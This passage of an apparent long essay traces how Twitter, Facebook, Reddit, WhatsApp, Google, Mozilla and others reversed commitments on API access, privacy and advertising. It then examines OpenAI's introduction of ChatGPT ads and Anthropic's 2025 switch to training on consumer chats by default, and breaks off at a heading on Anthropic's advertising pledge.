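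Facebook's application of the rule is harder to defend. Six4Three, which had made an app for finding friends' swimsuit photographs, sued after losing access and obtained internal Facebook emails. Damian Collins, who chaired a UK parliamentary committee, seized copies and published a selection in December 2018. The emails indicated that Facebook had kept "whitelists" of companies with fuller access after the change. Research Live's *Parliament releases Facebook documents* names Netflix and Lyft among them. Collins also concluded that Facebook had linked access to friends' data to a developer's financial value to the company, according to bit-tech's *Collins publishes Facebook document trove*.

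Facebook replied that the emails were out of context, and that the favoured companies had received lists of friends but not the friends' private information. The first objection is partly fair, since a company suing Facebook had gathered the documents. Still, a developer's commercial value does not justify exempting it from a rule that protects people who never consented. Facebook seems to have had a good privacy reason for the rule but to have made some exceptions for commercial reasons.

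Facebook restricted its APIs again after the Cambridge Analytica scandal became front-page news in March 2018. This time the restrictions hurt academics badly, and *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) calls the change a severe blow to social media research. That December, just before Parliament published the emails, Facebook dropped its rule against apps that copied its core features.

In December 2020 the FTC sued Facebook, arguing that it had illegally protected a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp and by denying rivals access to its APIs. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the complaint in June 2021, mainly because the agency had not adequately supported its claim that Facebook had a monopoly. He also held that a general policy of refusing access to competitors is lawful. He wrote that cutting off a particular app might have been illegal, but that the FTC could not seek an injunction because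 all the cut-offs in question took place in 2013, seven years before the suit.

The FTC rewrote its complaint, and in 2022 Judge Boasberg let the case proceed without the claims about API access, as Next TV reported in *Court Allows FTC's Facebook Antitrust Suit To Proceed*. After a trial, he ruled for Meta on the remaining claims in November 2025. In the United States, antitrust law is therefore unlikely to help a developer who loses access unless the platform is a monopolist and someone sues quickly. The public did not see Zuckerberg's email about Vine until nearly six years after he sent it.

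### Reddit

Reddit, a collection of discussion forums run by volunteer moderators, began offering a free API in about 2008. For years many people read the site on their phones through outside apps, and Reddit released its current app only in 2016. Moderators often preferred the outside apps for their better tools, and blind users relied on some of them because they worked with screen readers.

The best known was Apollo, an iPhone app by Christian Selig, an independent developer. By Selig's account, a Reddit employee told him in a call in January 2023 to expect no change to the API in the short or medium term, and probably not for years. The remark was made to one developer and was not binding. Less than three months later, in April, Reddit announced that it would charge large users of its data. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said this was because AI companies were training language models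 on Reddit's posts, according to Fortune (2023). Selig says Reddit also assured him that its prices would be reasonable and nothing like Twitter's.

At the end of May, Selig learned that the price would be 24 cents per 1,000 calls. Apollo was making about 7 billion calls a month, so it would owe roughly $1.7 million a month, or $20 million a year. Selig calculated that this came to $2.50 a month for an average Apollo user, and estimated that Reddit earned about 12 cents a month from a typical user of its own. His estimate was rough, and people who seek out a special app are probably heavier users who would see more advertisements. But they would have to bring in about 20 times as much advertising revenue as a typical user for the price to only replace what Reddit was losing.

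Reddit gave developers 30 days before charging began. Selig had already sold yearly subscriptions at prices that could not cover the new fees, so he closed Apollo on 30 June and expected to owe about $250,000 in refunds. Several other popular apps shut down at the same time, though a few others stayed open by charging users more.

Huffman argued that Reddit, which was not yet profitable, could no longer subsidise other businesses. That was a fair reason to charge something. Reddit also kept access free for small-scale use, which it said covered more than 90% of apps, and exempted moderation tools and some non-commercial apps for people with disabilities. The size of the charge and the short notice were harder to defend, given what Selig said he had heard in January.

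Moderators protested on 12 June by making more than 8,000 forums private, most of them for two days. Reddit did not change its price. Many organisers had announced when they would reopen, so Reddit only had to wait, and Huffman told employees that the protest had not significantly affected revenue and would pass. When some forums stayed closed, Reddit warned their moderators that it could replace them. Moderators had less leverage than Unity's customers, who could take their next game and its fees to a competitor. The moderators paid Reddit nothing, could not take a forum's members or archive with them, and had closed the forums using controls that belonged to Reddit.

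Reddit went public in March 2024. In its filing, it disclosed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million in total over the following few years. Reuters reported that Google alone was paying about $60 million a year.

### Which explanations fit the dates

The changes between 2012 and 2015 fit well with the explanation that platforms were responding to competition from outside apps. Twitter capped clients after it had bought one and begun showing advertisements, and it blocked Meerkat as Periscope was about to launch. Facebook cut off Vine on the day it appeared. Datasift became a competitor only because Twitter bought another company in its line of business, so a developer can avoid competing with a platform for years and still end up doing so. Competition explains less about the changes in 2023, when Twitterrific had been around for 16 years, and it does not explain why Twitter ended free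 access for academics, who were not competing with it.

Because companies are always under some pressure for revenue, that pressure is a good guide to the direction of a change but a poor guide to its timing. It was unusually strong before several of these closures. Stratechery connected the Datasift decision with Twitter's slowing user growth, which led the company to try to earn more from each user. Dang reported that, after Musk's purchase, Twitter owed interest on about $13 billion of new debt while its US advertising revenue fell by at least 55% from a year earlier in every month. Reddit was preparing to sell shares. But almost no academics could pay Twitter's new prices, so the prices brought in almost no money from them. The effect was closer to ending their access, which saved Twitter the cost of serving them.

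A change of ownership explains at most one of these episodes. Musk blocked third-party Twitter clients less than three months after taking over, and the previous managers had recently been opening up to developers. But Twitter had no new owner when it changed its policies in 2012 and 2015. Zuckerberg controlled Facebook throughout, and Huffman had run Reddit since 2015. A takeover can make a reversal faster and harsher, but stable ownership does little to prevent one.

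Privacy fits Facebook in 2014 and 2018. It does not fit Twitter or Reddit, where the APIs mostly supplied posts that anyone could read.

The value of data for training AI cannot explain how platforms treated developers before late 2022, but the timing of later events suggests it may have played a part. Within days of ChatGPT's release, Musk wrote that he had paused OpenAI's access to Twitter's database, according to Fortune (2022). Reddit's licensing income shows that its data was worth a great deal to AI companies. X did not ban the use of its posts for training large models until June 2025. Vidonne (2025), in *X ban using its content or API*, suspects that X wanted to keep the posts for its own models.

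This explains why Reddit would charge Google better than it explains why Reddit would charge Selig for Apollo, which displayed posts to people and did not train models on them. Reddit could have offered such apps a cheaper licence that prohibited training, as X's later terms did. The value of AI data may explain why Reddit began charging in 2023, but Reddit still chose to charge Apollo that rate.

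In most of these cases, the company restricted access because it had found a way to sell what it was giving away, or because the access helped a rival. Twitter had no advertisements in 2006 for outside clients to leave out, and nobody was offering Reddit millions of dollars for its archive in 2008. The exception is Facebook's withdrawal of friends' data, which it should arguably never have offered. In *Living In A Post Facebook, Twitter, and Instagram API World*, Lane (2018), who writes about APIs for a living, blames business models. He argues that these companies made their money from advertising and neglected to manage their free APIs, then tightened them when problems began to affect revenue and worry investors. In his view, far fewer people would have had reason to complain if the companies had charged for some access and reviewed apps properly from the start.

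### An API that lasted

Lane's counterexample is Amazon S3, a service that lets other companies store files on Amazon's computers. Amazon launched it in March 2006, six months before Twitter's API, at 15 cents per gigabyte per month. Ten years later the standard price had dropped to about 2.3 cents, and software written for the original service generally still worked. In 2019 Amazon announced that it would stop supporting an old format for the web addresses of stored files. Customers objected, and within days the company exempted existing storage areas. It later postponed the change for new ones.

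Amazon charged for S3 from the first day, so it earned more when its customers' software became popular. Twitter, however, could not reliably show advertisements to people who switched to third-party clients such as Twitterrific. Amazon also had large business customers and soon faced competition from Microsoft and Google. Some rivals copied the S3 interface so that customers could move their software without rewriting it.

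Moving the data was harder, because for many years Amazon charged customers to transfer large amounts out. This partly locked customers in, and the theory of bargains and rip-offs predicts higher prices for them. That increase never came, probably because Amazon charged everyone the same published prices, and a rise would have put off new customers in a fast-growing market.

Charging by use does not guarantee that a platform will treat developers well, though. Google had charged heavy users of its Maps API for years when, in 2018, it raised the price of a basic interactive map from 50 cents to $7 per 1,000 views and cut the free allowance from 25,000 views a day to about 28,000 a month. Google had fewer strong competitors in maps than Amazon had in storage, and a small website that had built its pages around Google's maps had little bargaining power.

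AI companies mostly charge developers by usage, as Amazon does, so they usually earn more when a developer grows. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also sell chatbots and coding tools that compete with products built on their APIs, as Twitter's own app competed with Twitterrific. An AI company can therefore still gain from taking over a developer's business, especially once its own product earns more per user than the API does.

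## How platforms treated users after promising privacy or no advertising

Most developers who built on free APIs had nothing in writing about how long the access would last. Several founders, however, told ordinary users that their company would not track them, sell their data or show them advertisements. How long companies kept these promises varied widely, even between promises made by the same company.

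### Facebook and the 30% rule

When Facebook started in 2004, its main competitor, MySpace, was also free, so Facebook couldn't compete on price. Srinivasan, a former advertising executive, argues in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019) that it competed partly on privacy. People needed a university email address to join, and by default only their friends and classmates could see their profiles, whereas anyone could read a MySpace profile. Defaults matter because people rarely change them. Srinivasan cites a 2005 study of more than 4,000 students on Facebook, of whom 1.2% had changed their privacy settings.

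Facebook also promised in its December 2004 privacy policy that "we do not and will not use cookies to collect private information". Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's computer and can read later. Judging by the passages Srinivasan quotes, Facebook had replaced that promise by February 2006, 14 months later, with a description of a cookie that remembered a user's login, and did so without announcing the change.

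In November 2007 Facebook launched Beacon, which tracked what people did on other companies' websites and showed it to their Facebook friends. Cathryn Harris sued Blockbuster over its part in Beacon. A Facebook executive told the *New York Times* that the company received no information about a purchase if the user declined to share it. Within hours a security researcher, Stefan Berteau, showed that this was false, and Facebook soon confirmed his findings. Users petitioned and sued, and some partners withdrew. Zuckerberg apologised, and Facebook eventually closed Beacon.

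In February 2009 Facebook offered users a vote on future changes to its terms and privacy policy. Zuckerberg said the company was arranging things so that "we can't just put in a new terms of service without everyone's permission". But a vote would bind Facebook only if more than 30% of users took part. Turnout in the first vote, that April, was 0.32%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). About three-quarters of those voters preferred the new terms, and Facebook treated the result as valid despite the low turnout. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reported that Facebook's general counsel also said the company would lower the threshold.

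Eight months later Facebook made some of every user's information public, including names, profile pictures, home cities and friend lists, which some users had previously hidden. It also showed users a settings screen, which recommended that those who had not already customised their settings share their posts with everyone. This change was among the conduct that led to the FTC's 2012 order. Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* describes a ballot in June 2012 as only the second the site had held, so Facebook never put the change to a vote.

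The third and last vote, in December 2012, was partly on whether to keep the voting system. Facebook argued that the system had encouraged "the quantity of comments over their quality", according to AFP's *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012). Elliot Schrage, a Facebook vice president, reported in *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) that 589,141 of the 668,872 voters, or 88%, wanted to keep the existing policies. Turnout was about 0.07% of Facebook's billion users, and a binding result would have needed about 450 times as many voters. Facebook adopted the changes the next day. They ended user voting and, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*, let the company combine its data with Instagram's.

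Facebook users had the right to vote for three years and ten months. That right did little to bind the company from the start, because the turnout threshold was still 30% in 2012 and the highest turnout had been about 0.3%. Facebook had honoured one low-turnout vote in which users agreed with the company, but set aside another in which they disagreed.

### Did privacy worsen because rivals disappeared?

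Srinivasan thinks competition explains the timing. Her best evidence is a comparison between Beacon and what Facebook did seven years later. In 2010 Facebook began offering other websites a "Like" button, which loads from Facebook's servers, so Facebook can learn which page someone is reading even if they never click the button. For years it said it did not use this information for advertising. In June 2014 it announced that it would, and unlike with Beacon, it did not retreat. By then, she argues, MySpace and dozens of other rivals had left the market and users had no alternative.

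Facebook wanted much the same thing both times. It was already trying to track people across the web in 2007, so a growing desire for revenue cannot fully explain its later conduct. It had also become better able to get away with tracking, and Doctorow gives the same explanation for why services get worse.

The rest of the chronology fits less well. Facebook apparently dropped its written commitment on cookies in 2006, when MySpace was far larger, and loosened its defaults in 2009, when MySpace was still competing. In 2010 MySpace advertised better privacy controls to win people back, but it kept losing to Facebook. Srinivasan's list of departed rivals also wrongly includes hi5 and BlackPlanet, which one of her footnotes describes as still in business.

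Facebook also went public in May 2012, and its share price then fell, partly because investors worried about advertising growth. Tracking by advertisers also became more common across the web between 2007 and 2014. One company's history isn't enough to separate these causes cleanly. Competition seems to have made Facebook more likely to back down after a public outcry, but it did little to stop changes that most users didn't notice.

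Competition alone does not ensure that a company keeps its promises about privacy or advertising. When Judge Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025, he found that it now faced serious competition from TikTok and YouTube, yet Meta brought advertising to WhatsApp that same year. A rival puts pressure on a company mainly over whatever the rival does better, and people do not choose TikTok for its privacy.

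### WhatsApp

Jan Koum and Brian Acton founded WhatsApp in 2009 after long careers at Yahoo, where they had worked on advertising and come to dislike it. Koum explained why in a June 2012 blog post, reprinted in Mother Jones' *WhatsApp, Bought by Facebook for $19 Billion, Promotes a Radical Anti-Corporate Message* (2014). He argued that a company that sells advertisements has to gather data about its users and ends up treating them as the product. Instead of selling advertisements, WhatsApp charged users about a dollar a year, usually after a free first year.

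Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp in February 2014. In a post published by NDTV, Koum told users that nothing would change, that WhatsApp would "operate independently", and that they could count on "absolutely no ads interrupting your communication". Sequoia Capital, WhatsApp's investor, wrote that Facebook had assured the founders the app would remain free of advertising.

A month later, in WhatsApp's *Setting the record straight*, Koum called speculation to the contrary "baseless and unfounded". He listed things the company did not know about its users, such as names, birthdays and home addresses, and said it had no plans to change that. The list did not include phone numbers, which WhatsApp needed to work.

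WhatsApp dropped its fee in January 2016, explaining that many of its users had no payment card (Fortune, 2016). This helped users in the short run, but it removed the income that was supposed to make advertising unnecessary.

In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would connect users' phone numbers with Facebook's systems, partly so that Facebook could show them "more relevant ads". It still promised an app without third-party banner advertisements. Existing users had a limited time to opt out. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained to the FTC that WhatsApp was transferring data it had already collected (EPIC, 2016). The *Gateway* case had concerned the same issue. Facebook suspended the use of this data for advertising in Europe later that year after privacy regulators objected.

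The EU's fine was only for misleading regulators. While they were reviewing the purchase in 2014, Facebook told them that it could not reliably match WhatsApp accounts with Facebook accounts automatically. The European Commission announced in *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) that matching had already been possible and that Facebook staff had known it. The fine was little more than half a percent of the $22 billion that Facebook eventually paid for WhatsApp, and the Commission left its approval of the purchase in place.

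The same announcement complicates Srinivasan's theory again. In 2014 the Commission concluded that people would still have plenty of other messaging apps to choose from. Less than two years later, Facebook started using WhatsApp data. Other messaging apps were available, but few people could leave WhatsApp unless their friends left too.

Acton left in 2017 and Koum in 2018, after disputes with Facebook over data and advertising. Acton had suggested charging users after a certain number of free messages. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, replied that this would not scale. Acton says he told her she meant it would not make as much money. Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts the exchange in *WhatsApp introduces ads, fulfilling a plan its cofounders hated* (2025).

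WhatsApp introduced advertising on 16 June 2025, two days short of 13 years after Koum's original post. According to Meta's *Helping You Find More Channels and Businesses on WhatsApp* (2025), the ads appear only in the Updates tab, where people follow channels and view short-lived posts. Meta chooses them using details such as a person's city, language and followed channels, as well as information from Facebook and Instagram if the person has linked WhatsApp to a shared Meta account. Ads were due to reach European users later, and in February 2026 Tar's *WhatsApp to press ahead with global ads rollout, including in EU* reported that the exact timing was still unknown.

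| What users heard | When | What happened | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small fee would pay for the service | February 2014 | WhatsApp dropped the fee in January 2016 | 1 year 11 months |
| WhatsApp would operate independently and nothing would change | February 2014 | Data sharing with Facebook began in August 2016 | 2 years 6 months |
| The app would remain free of advertising | February 2014 | Advertisements began in June 2025 | 11 years 4 months |
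| No advertisements would interrupt chats | February 2014 | Still true in December 2026 | 12 years 10 months so far |

Meta can argue that it has kept the promise about interruptions as Koum worded it, but not Sequoia's broader version. The most visible part of the promise lasted more than four times as long as WhatsApp's independence in handling user data. That may be because Facebook could profit from phone numbers by using them to improve the advertisements on its own site, without changing how WhatsApp looked. Anyone who judged the promise by opening the app would have thought it was intact for nine years after that independence ended.

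### Google

Google's founders criticised advertising before they started the company. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), written at Stanford, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". They reasoned that the better a search engine is, the fewer advertisements people need to find what they want. In their example, the top result when they searched their prototype for "cellular phone" was a study of the dangers of phoning while driving. A search engine would struggle to justify that result to phone companies that were paying it. People raised a similar concern when OpenAI brought advertising to ChatGPT.

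Brin and Page wanted at least one good search engine to stay in universities, but they never promised to keep advertising off their own. Google took venture capital in 1999 and opened its self-service advertising system, AdWords, in October 2000. Anyone who read their paper as a forecast of what they would do would have been wrong within about two years.

By 2004, when Google was preparing to go public, nearly all its revenue came from advertising. Its founders wrote in the prospectus, under the heading "Don't be evil", that they would give up some short-term gains to do good things for the world. The promise was so vague that a user could hardly show Google had broken it. In 2018 the company removed most mentions of the phrase from its code of conduct, leaving one near the end, and no user lost anything specific as a result.

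The prospectus also contained checkable statements. Google said it did not accept payment for its search results and labelled advertisements clearly. It still does not sell places in its ordinary results, although advertisements take up more of the page than they used to. Google also said it did not charge merchants to appear in Froogle, its shopping search. That policy lasted eight years, until Google made its American shopping listings entirely paid in 2012. It brought back free listings alongside the paid ones in 2020.

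After buying the advertising company DoubleClick, Google said it would not combine DoubleClick's records of people's browsing with information that identified them unless they opted in. It removed that restriction in June 2016. Existing users still had to agree to the change, but Google combined the records by default for new accounts.

### Mozilla

Pressure from outside shareholders can't explain all of these reversals, because Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is wholly owned by the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation. Until February 2025, Mozilla answered the question of whether Firefox sold personal data with "Nope. Never have, never will." It deleted that answer when it introduced terms of use for the browser. Users were also alarmed by a clause giving Mozilla a broad licence to use whatever they typed into Firefox, which Mozilla rewrote within days.

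Mozilla explained that some laws define a "sale" of data broadly. California's definition, for instance, can cover giving another company access to personal information in return for something valuable, even if no money changes hands. Mozilla said it still did not sell data "in the way that most people think about" selling it. It did share some data with partners for optional advertisements on Firefox's new-tab page and for sponsored suggestions in the search bar. Mozilla said it first removed identifying details or combined many people's data.

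The explanation is plausible, and nobody has shown that Mozilla began selling people's browsing histories. But the explanation doesn't account well for the timing, since California's law had been in force since January 2020. Mozilla could also have replaced the old sentence with a narrower commitment, such as never giving advertisers anything that identifies a user, but it only described its present practice.

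Mozilla is owned by a nonprofit, so no outside investor can demand a larger profit, but it still has to pay its staff. Most of its income has come from search engines, mainly Google, which pays to be the default in Firefox. In June 2024 Mozilla bought an advertising technology company. Two months later a judge ruled that Google had used such default deals to protect an illegal monopoly, which put Mozilla's search income at risk. A nonprofit's subsidiary with large costs and one dominant customer can face much the same pressure to sell advertising as an ordinary company.

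### Promises that lasted

Craigslist, the classified advertising site, has kept most of its listings free since Craig Newmark started it as an email list in 1995. It has added fees slowly, and now charges for job advertisements in many places and for some property and car listings. For most of its history it has charged mainly businesses, but in 2019 it began charging private sellers $5 to list a car.

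Newmark and the chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, owned most of Craigslist and had little interest in maximizing profit. The auction site eBay bought about 28% of the company in 2004 but could not change their minds. They adopted a plan to stop eBay from gaining more influence, but in 2010 a Delaware court struck it down, ruling that directors of a for-profit company could not use such a defence merely to protect its public-service culture from a shareholder. eBay still lacked the votes to impose fees, and it sold its shares back in 2015. Craigslist's users depend on the preferences of the two owners, and a sale or an inheritance could pass control to someone with different ones.

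Signal, a private messaging app, has carried no advertising since its launch in 2014. Brian Acton helped set up the nonprofit foundation behind it in 2018, a few months after leaving WhatsApp, and lent it more than $100 million without interest. In 2023, Signal estimated that it would soon need about $50 million a year. Donations cover part of that, but depending so heavily on one lender makes the service vulnerable.

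Low running costs helped WhatsApp, Craigslist and Signal refuse advertising for years, but they are not enough to explain why Craigslist and Signal kept their promises. WhatsApp had roughly 50 employees and 450 million users when Facebook bought it, and had not spent any of its investor's money, according to TechCentral's *WhatsApp founders hated ads*. Craigslist and Signal have also operated with staffs of around 50. WhatsApp's owners sold to a company with other plans, while Craigslist's majority owners chose not to sell. Nobody owns shares in Signal's foundation, so Acton could not sell it as he sold WhatsApp.

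Signal has also made its promise harder to break by collecting very little data. When an American grand jury demanded a user's records in 2016, Signal could provide only the date the account was created and the date it last connected. Someone who took control of Signal could add advertisements, but would have no archive of conversations or contacts to use for targeting them. To build one, they would have to change the app, and outside programmers could spot the change because the code is public.

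## What AI companies have done so far on data, advertising and access

AI companies have served the public for so short a time that few of their policies have been tested for long, but several have already changed. ChatGPT introduced advertising after a little over three years, compared with 16 years for WhatsApp.

### How advertising came to ChatGPT

In May 2024, Altman described ads as a last resort and called the combination of ads and AI "sort of uniquely unsettling to me," according to Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI’s Privacy Policy and Ads Principles seem at odds* (2026). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026) connects the company's later turn to ads with internal forecasts that it would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026. Turning to ads when facing losses of that size is roughly consistent with calling them a last resort.

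On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles and more specific rules. Only logged-in adults on the free plan or on Go, an $8-a-month plan, would see ads. The ads would appear below answers, relate to the current conversation and avoid "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". OpenAI qualified these rules with phrases such as "to start" and "during our test", so they committed the company to little beyond the initial test.

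The test started on 9 February. By then OpenAI was choosing ads by people's past chats and their responses to earlier ads as well as by the current topic, as it explained in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Six weeks later it had more than 600 advertisers and an annualized revenue of $100 million, according to PPC Land (2026). (An annualized figure scales recent sales up to a full year.)

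OpenAI loosened several rules in April. It stopped automatically blocking ads in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. *Ad policies* (2026), published by OpenAI, describes this change in its changelog as "a more precise approach". OpenAI also began showing ads to people who had not logged in, and revised its US privacy policy to say that advertisers may send it records of people's purchases. Meanwhile, PPC Land reported that the price of a thousand ad views had fallen from $60 to as little as $25. In May OpenAI opened a self-service system where businesses could buy ads and pay by the click.

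In July OpenAI listed the kinds of regulated American health and finance companies it might approve as advertisers, including hospitals, health insurers, mortgage lenders and brokers. In August Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI was vetting these advertisers one at a time and still barred ads for legal services. By the end of that month, OpenAI had allowed licensed US lawyers to advertise too.

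ChatGPT's ad revenue reached an annualized $1 billion by the end of August, when ads were running in more than 40 countries, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). ChatGPT had 20,000 advertisers in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. MediaPost's *You're Not Hallucinating, ChatGPT Advertisers Jumped 67% In Just 14 Days* (2026) reported 60,000 on 7 October and 100,000 two weeks later. By then ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

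In October, OpenAI also tested display ads in ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT* (Bonifacic, 2026). One new format shows several pictures from an advertiser while the user waits for ChatGPT to generate an image. In early December OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said annualized ad revenue had been $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the higher number may only be a seasonal peak.

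### Which of OpenAI's advertising rules have held

At launch, OpenAI said ads could not appear near regulated topics, and gave health as its first example. This rule, which was not one of its five principles, is the one it has narrowed most. Under the current rules, someone who asks ChatGPT to compare health insurance plans may see an ad, while someone who describes their own serious illness should not. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* now rules out ads near "personal health" instead of "health". Search Engine Journal points out that OpenAI has updated its launch post three times without correcting the original sentence. OpenAI did record the change in its ad policy's changelog, but the policy is written for advertisers and few users are likely to read its changelog.

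SE Ranking, a company that sells ad-tracking tools, ran about 50,000 commercial questions through ChatGPT on one day in July and found ads on 26% of them and on 29% of the healthcare questions. Search Engine Journal warns that these were shopping questions, so the result does not show that OpenAI broke its rule about personal conversations. The result does suggest that ChatGPT no longer excludes ads just because a question is about healthcare.

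The first of OpenAI's five advertising principles, mission alignment, is that advertising always supports the company's mission and makes AI more accessible. Outsiders could not disprove this, because nearly any profitable ad helps pay for free access.

The second principle, answer independence, matters most to users and is hard to check. OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that ChatGPT has no access to them by default. A researcher could ask the same questions from accounts with and without ads and compare the recommendations. This might reveal crude favouritism, but it would miss a bias that OpenAI had trained into the model for everyone. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reported that OpenAI selects ads using a custom language model that interprets what a person wants over several turns of conversation.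 This is consistent with the principle, which allows the conversation to influence the ad but not the reverse.

Under the same principle, OpenAI promised to label ads and keep them separate from answers. Anyone can check whether it keeps this promise, and OpenAI says it still does. But in August OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. In advertising, a native ad usually takes the form of the material around it.

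OpenAI has kept to the wording of its third principle, conversation privacy. Advertisers receive totals of views and clicks, and nobody has shown that OpenAI sold them chats. But OpenAI has also begun exchanging other data. It takes in purchase records, shares cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners to promote its own products elsewhere, and turns marketing cookies on by default for free users, according to The Keyword. OpenAI says this is not selling data but acknowledges that some state laws class it as sharing for targeted advertising. Mozilla drew criticism over a similar distinction. OpenAI also offers advertisers "custom audiences", which on other platforms usually let an advertiser upload a list of people to reach. In February it had promised guardrails against narrow targeting but did not say what counted as too narrow.

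The fourth principle, choice and control, has also held, although the choices come with conditions. Free users can refuse ads if they accept fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. They can also turn off personalization, but OpenAI will still use the current chat to select ads. According to *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026), OpenAI gives some users a stronger choice by asking them to opt in before it personalizes anything.

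OpenAI also promised always to offer an ad-free paid tier. As *ChatGPT Shows Ads* notes, that allows ads in other paid tiers, and Go already has them. OpenAI could put ads in its $20 Plus plan but not its $200 Pro plan and still keep this promise, but it would be reversing its separate statement in January that Plus would not include ads.

OpenAI's last principle, long-term value, is that it does not try to maximize time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust ahead of revenue. Outsiders cannot check whether it follows this principle. In March it reported that ads had not affected its measures of trust, but it gave no figures. In January it had written that ads could help emerging brands compete, but in September it protected its own commercial position by reserving the right to decline ads that conflict with its "business interests, or competitive position".

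### Hitzig, Battelle and the case for free access

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models, resigned the week the ad test began. She explained why in a *New York Times* essay that DT Next republished. She does not think advertising is immoral, and she expected the first version of the ads to follow OpenAI's principles, but she worries that later versions may not. She writes that people have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts, partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda. She argues that a business that earns more by using this material will have "strong incentives to override its own rules". She cites Facebook, which promised its users control and a vote and then took both away.

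Ten months later, the record partly fits her argument. OpenAI has loosened its rules on subjects, advertisers and data, each time in a way that brings in more money, but it has not openly abandoned any of the five principles. She also suggested that OpenAI was already eroding its principle on engagement, because it reportedly aimed to increase ChatGPT's daily users. That is weaker evidence, since a company can attract more daily users without increasing the time each one spends.

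Hitzig proposed three remedies. Businesses that use AI to replace paid labour could pay a surcharge to subsidize access for everyone else, much as American phone companies pay into a fund for rural service. A board that included users' representatives could make binding decisions about which conversations a company may use for advertising. A cooperative with a legal duty to users could instead control their data, as the Swiss cooperative MIDATA does with its members' health records. OpenAI's principles include none of these remedies, and OpenAI can change the principles without anyone else's approval.

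John Battelle, who wrote a history of Google's early years, reached a similar view based on the launch itself. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) calls the small sponsored box at the bottom of the chat "harmless enough" and compares it with the first ads on Google and Facebook, which were also simple. Battelle thought OpenAI's pledges sounded familiar too, and noted that the company had reserved the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to reach people. The picture ads of October were a change of this kind.

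In September, Battelle (2026) estimated in *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* that ChatGPT ads would earn about $500 million in their first full year, against $169 million for Google's AdWords and $80 million for Facebook's news feed ads, after adjusting for inflation. The growth since then makes his estimate look low, but OpenAI will still almost certainly miss its internal target of $2.4 billion for 2026. Even if ads earned at the $1 billion annual rate from launch to the end of August and at the $3 billion rate for the rest of the year, they would bring in only about $1.6 billion. Battelle adds that Google and Facebook grew while advertisers were moving their budgets online, whereas OpenAI has to take business from those two companies. Missing its target while facing strong rivals would give OpenAI more reason to loosen its rules.

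OpenAI defends its advertising by saying that it funds free access. Altman said in January that many people want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay for it. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, and without ads OpenAI would have to give free users less or find the money elsewhere. Hitzig accepts much of this argument. She points out that the most expensive AI subscriptions cost $200 or more a month, and that Anthropic can do without ads partly because it has far fewer users.

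But advertising revenue is still small. Spread over 1.2 billion weekly users, $2 billion a year is about $1.70 each. That may cover only a modest part of the cost of serving a free user, so OpenAI can sincerely cite free access as a reason each time it expands advertising.

### Anthropic and its users' chats

Until August 2025, Anthropic largely ruled out training on consumers' chats. It had also shortened the default retention period for their data to 30 days, according to an earlier notice to users. On 28 August 2025, it announced that it would train on the chats and coding sessions of people on its Free, Pro and Max plans unless they opted out. *Anthropic users face a new choice* (Loizos, 2025) called this "a massive update".

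Existing users saw a pop-up window with a prominent "Accept" button and, below it, a smaller switch for allowing training, which Anthropic had set to "On", according to ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* (2025). Users could postpone the decision until 8 October, according to Anthropic's announcement (2025), though early reports gave the deadline as 28 September. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. If they allowed training, Anthropic could keep their data for five years, about 60 times as long as before. They could change their minds later, but could not withdraw data that Anthropic had already used.

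Anthropic announced the change, but it was still a reversal. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) compared the privacy policy before and after, and found that Anthropic had moved from an opt-in model to an opt-out one. Anthropic handled some of it well. It asked every user, left out deleted chats, and applied the new terms only to chats that people started or resumed afterwards, which respects the principle of the FTC's *Gateway* case. But the switch was on by default, so anyone who pressed the large button without noticing it agreed to training. If Anthropic wanted a considered answer, it could have left the switch off or offered two equal buttons.

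MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic said the data would help it build more capable models and better safeguards against misuse such as scams. Those reasons are plausible, but they were just as true when Anthropic adopted the earlier policy. The change is a case of time inconsistency, because Claude had many more users by 2025 and keeping the earlier policy meant forgoing much more data.

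Anthropic exempted customers on its commercial terms, including Claude for Work and Claude for Education. The exemption depended on the type of contract rather than on payment, so a person paying $100 or more a month for Max got the same training switch as someone on the free plan.

### Anthropic's pledge on advertising

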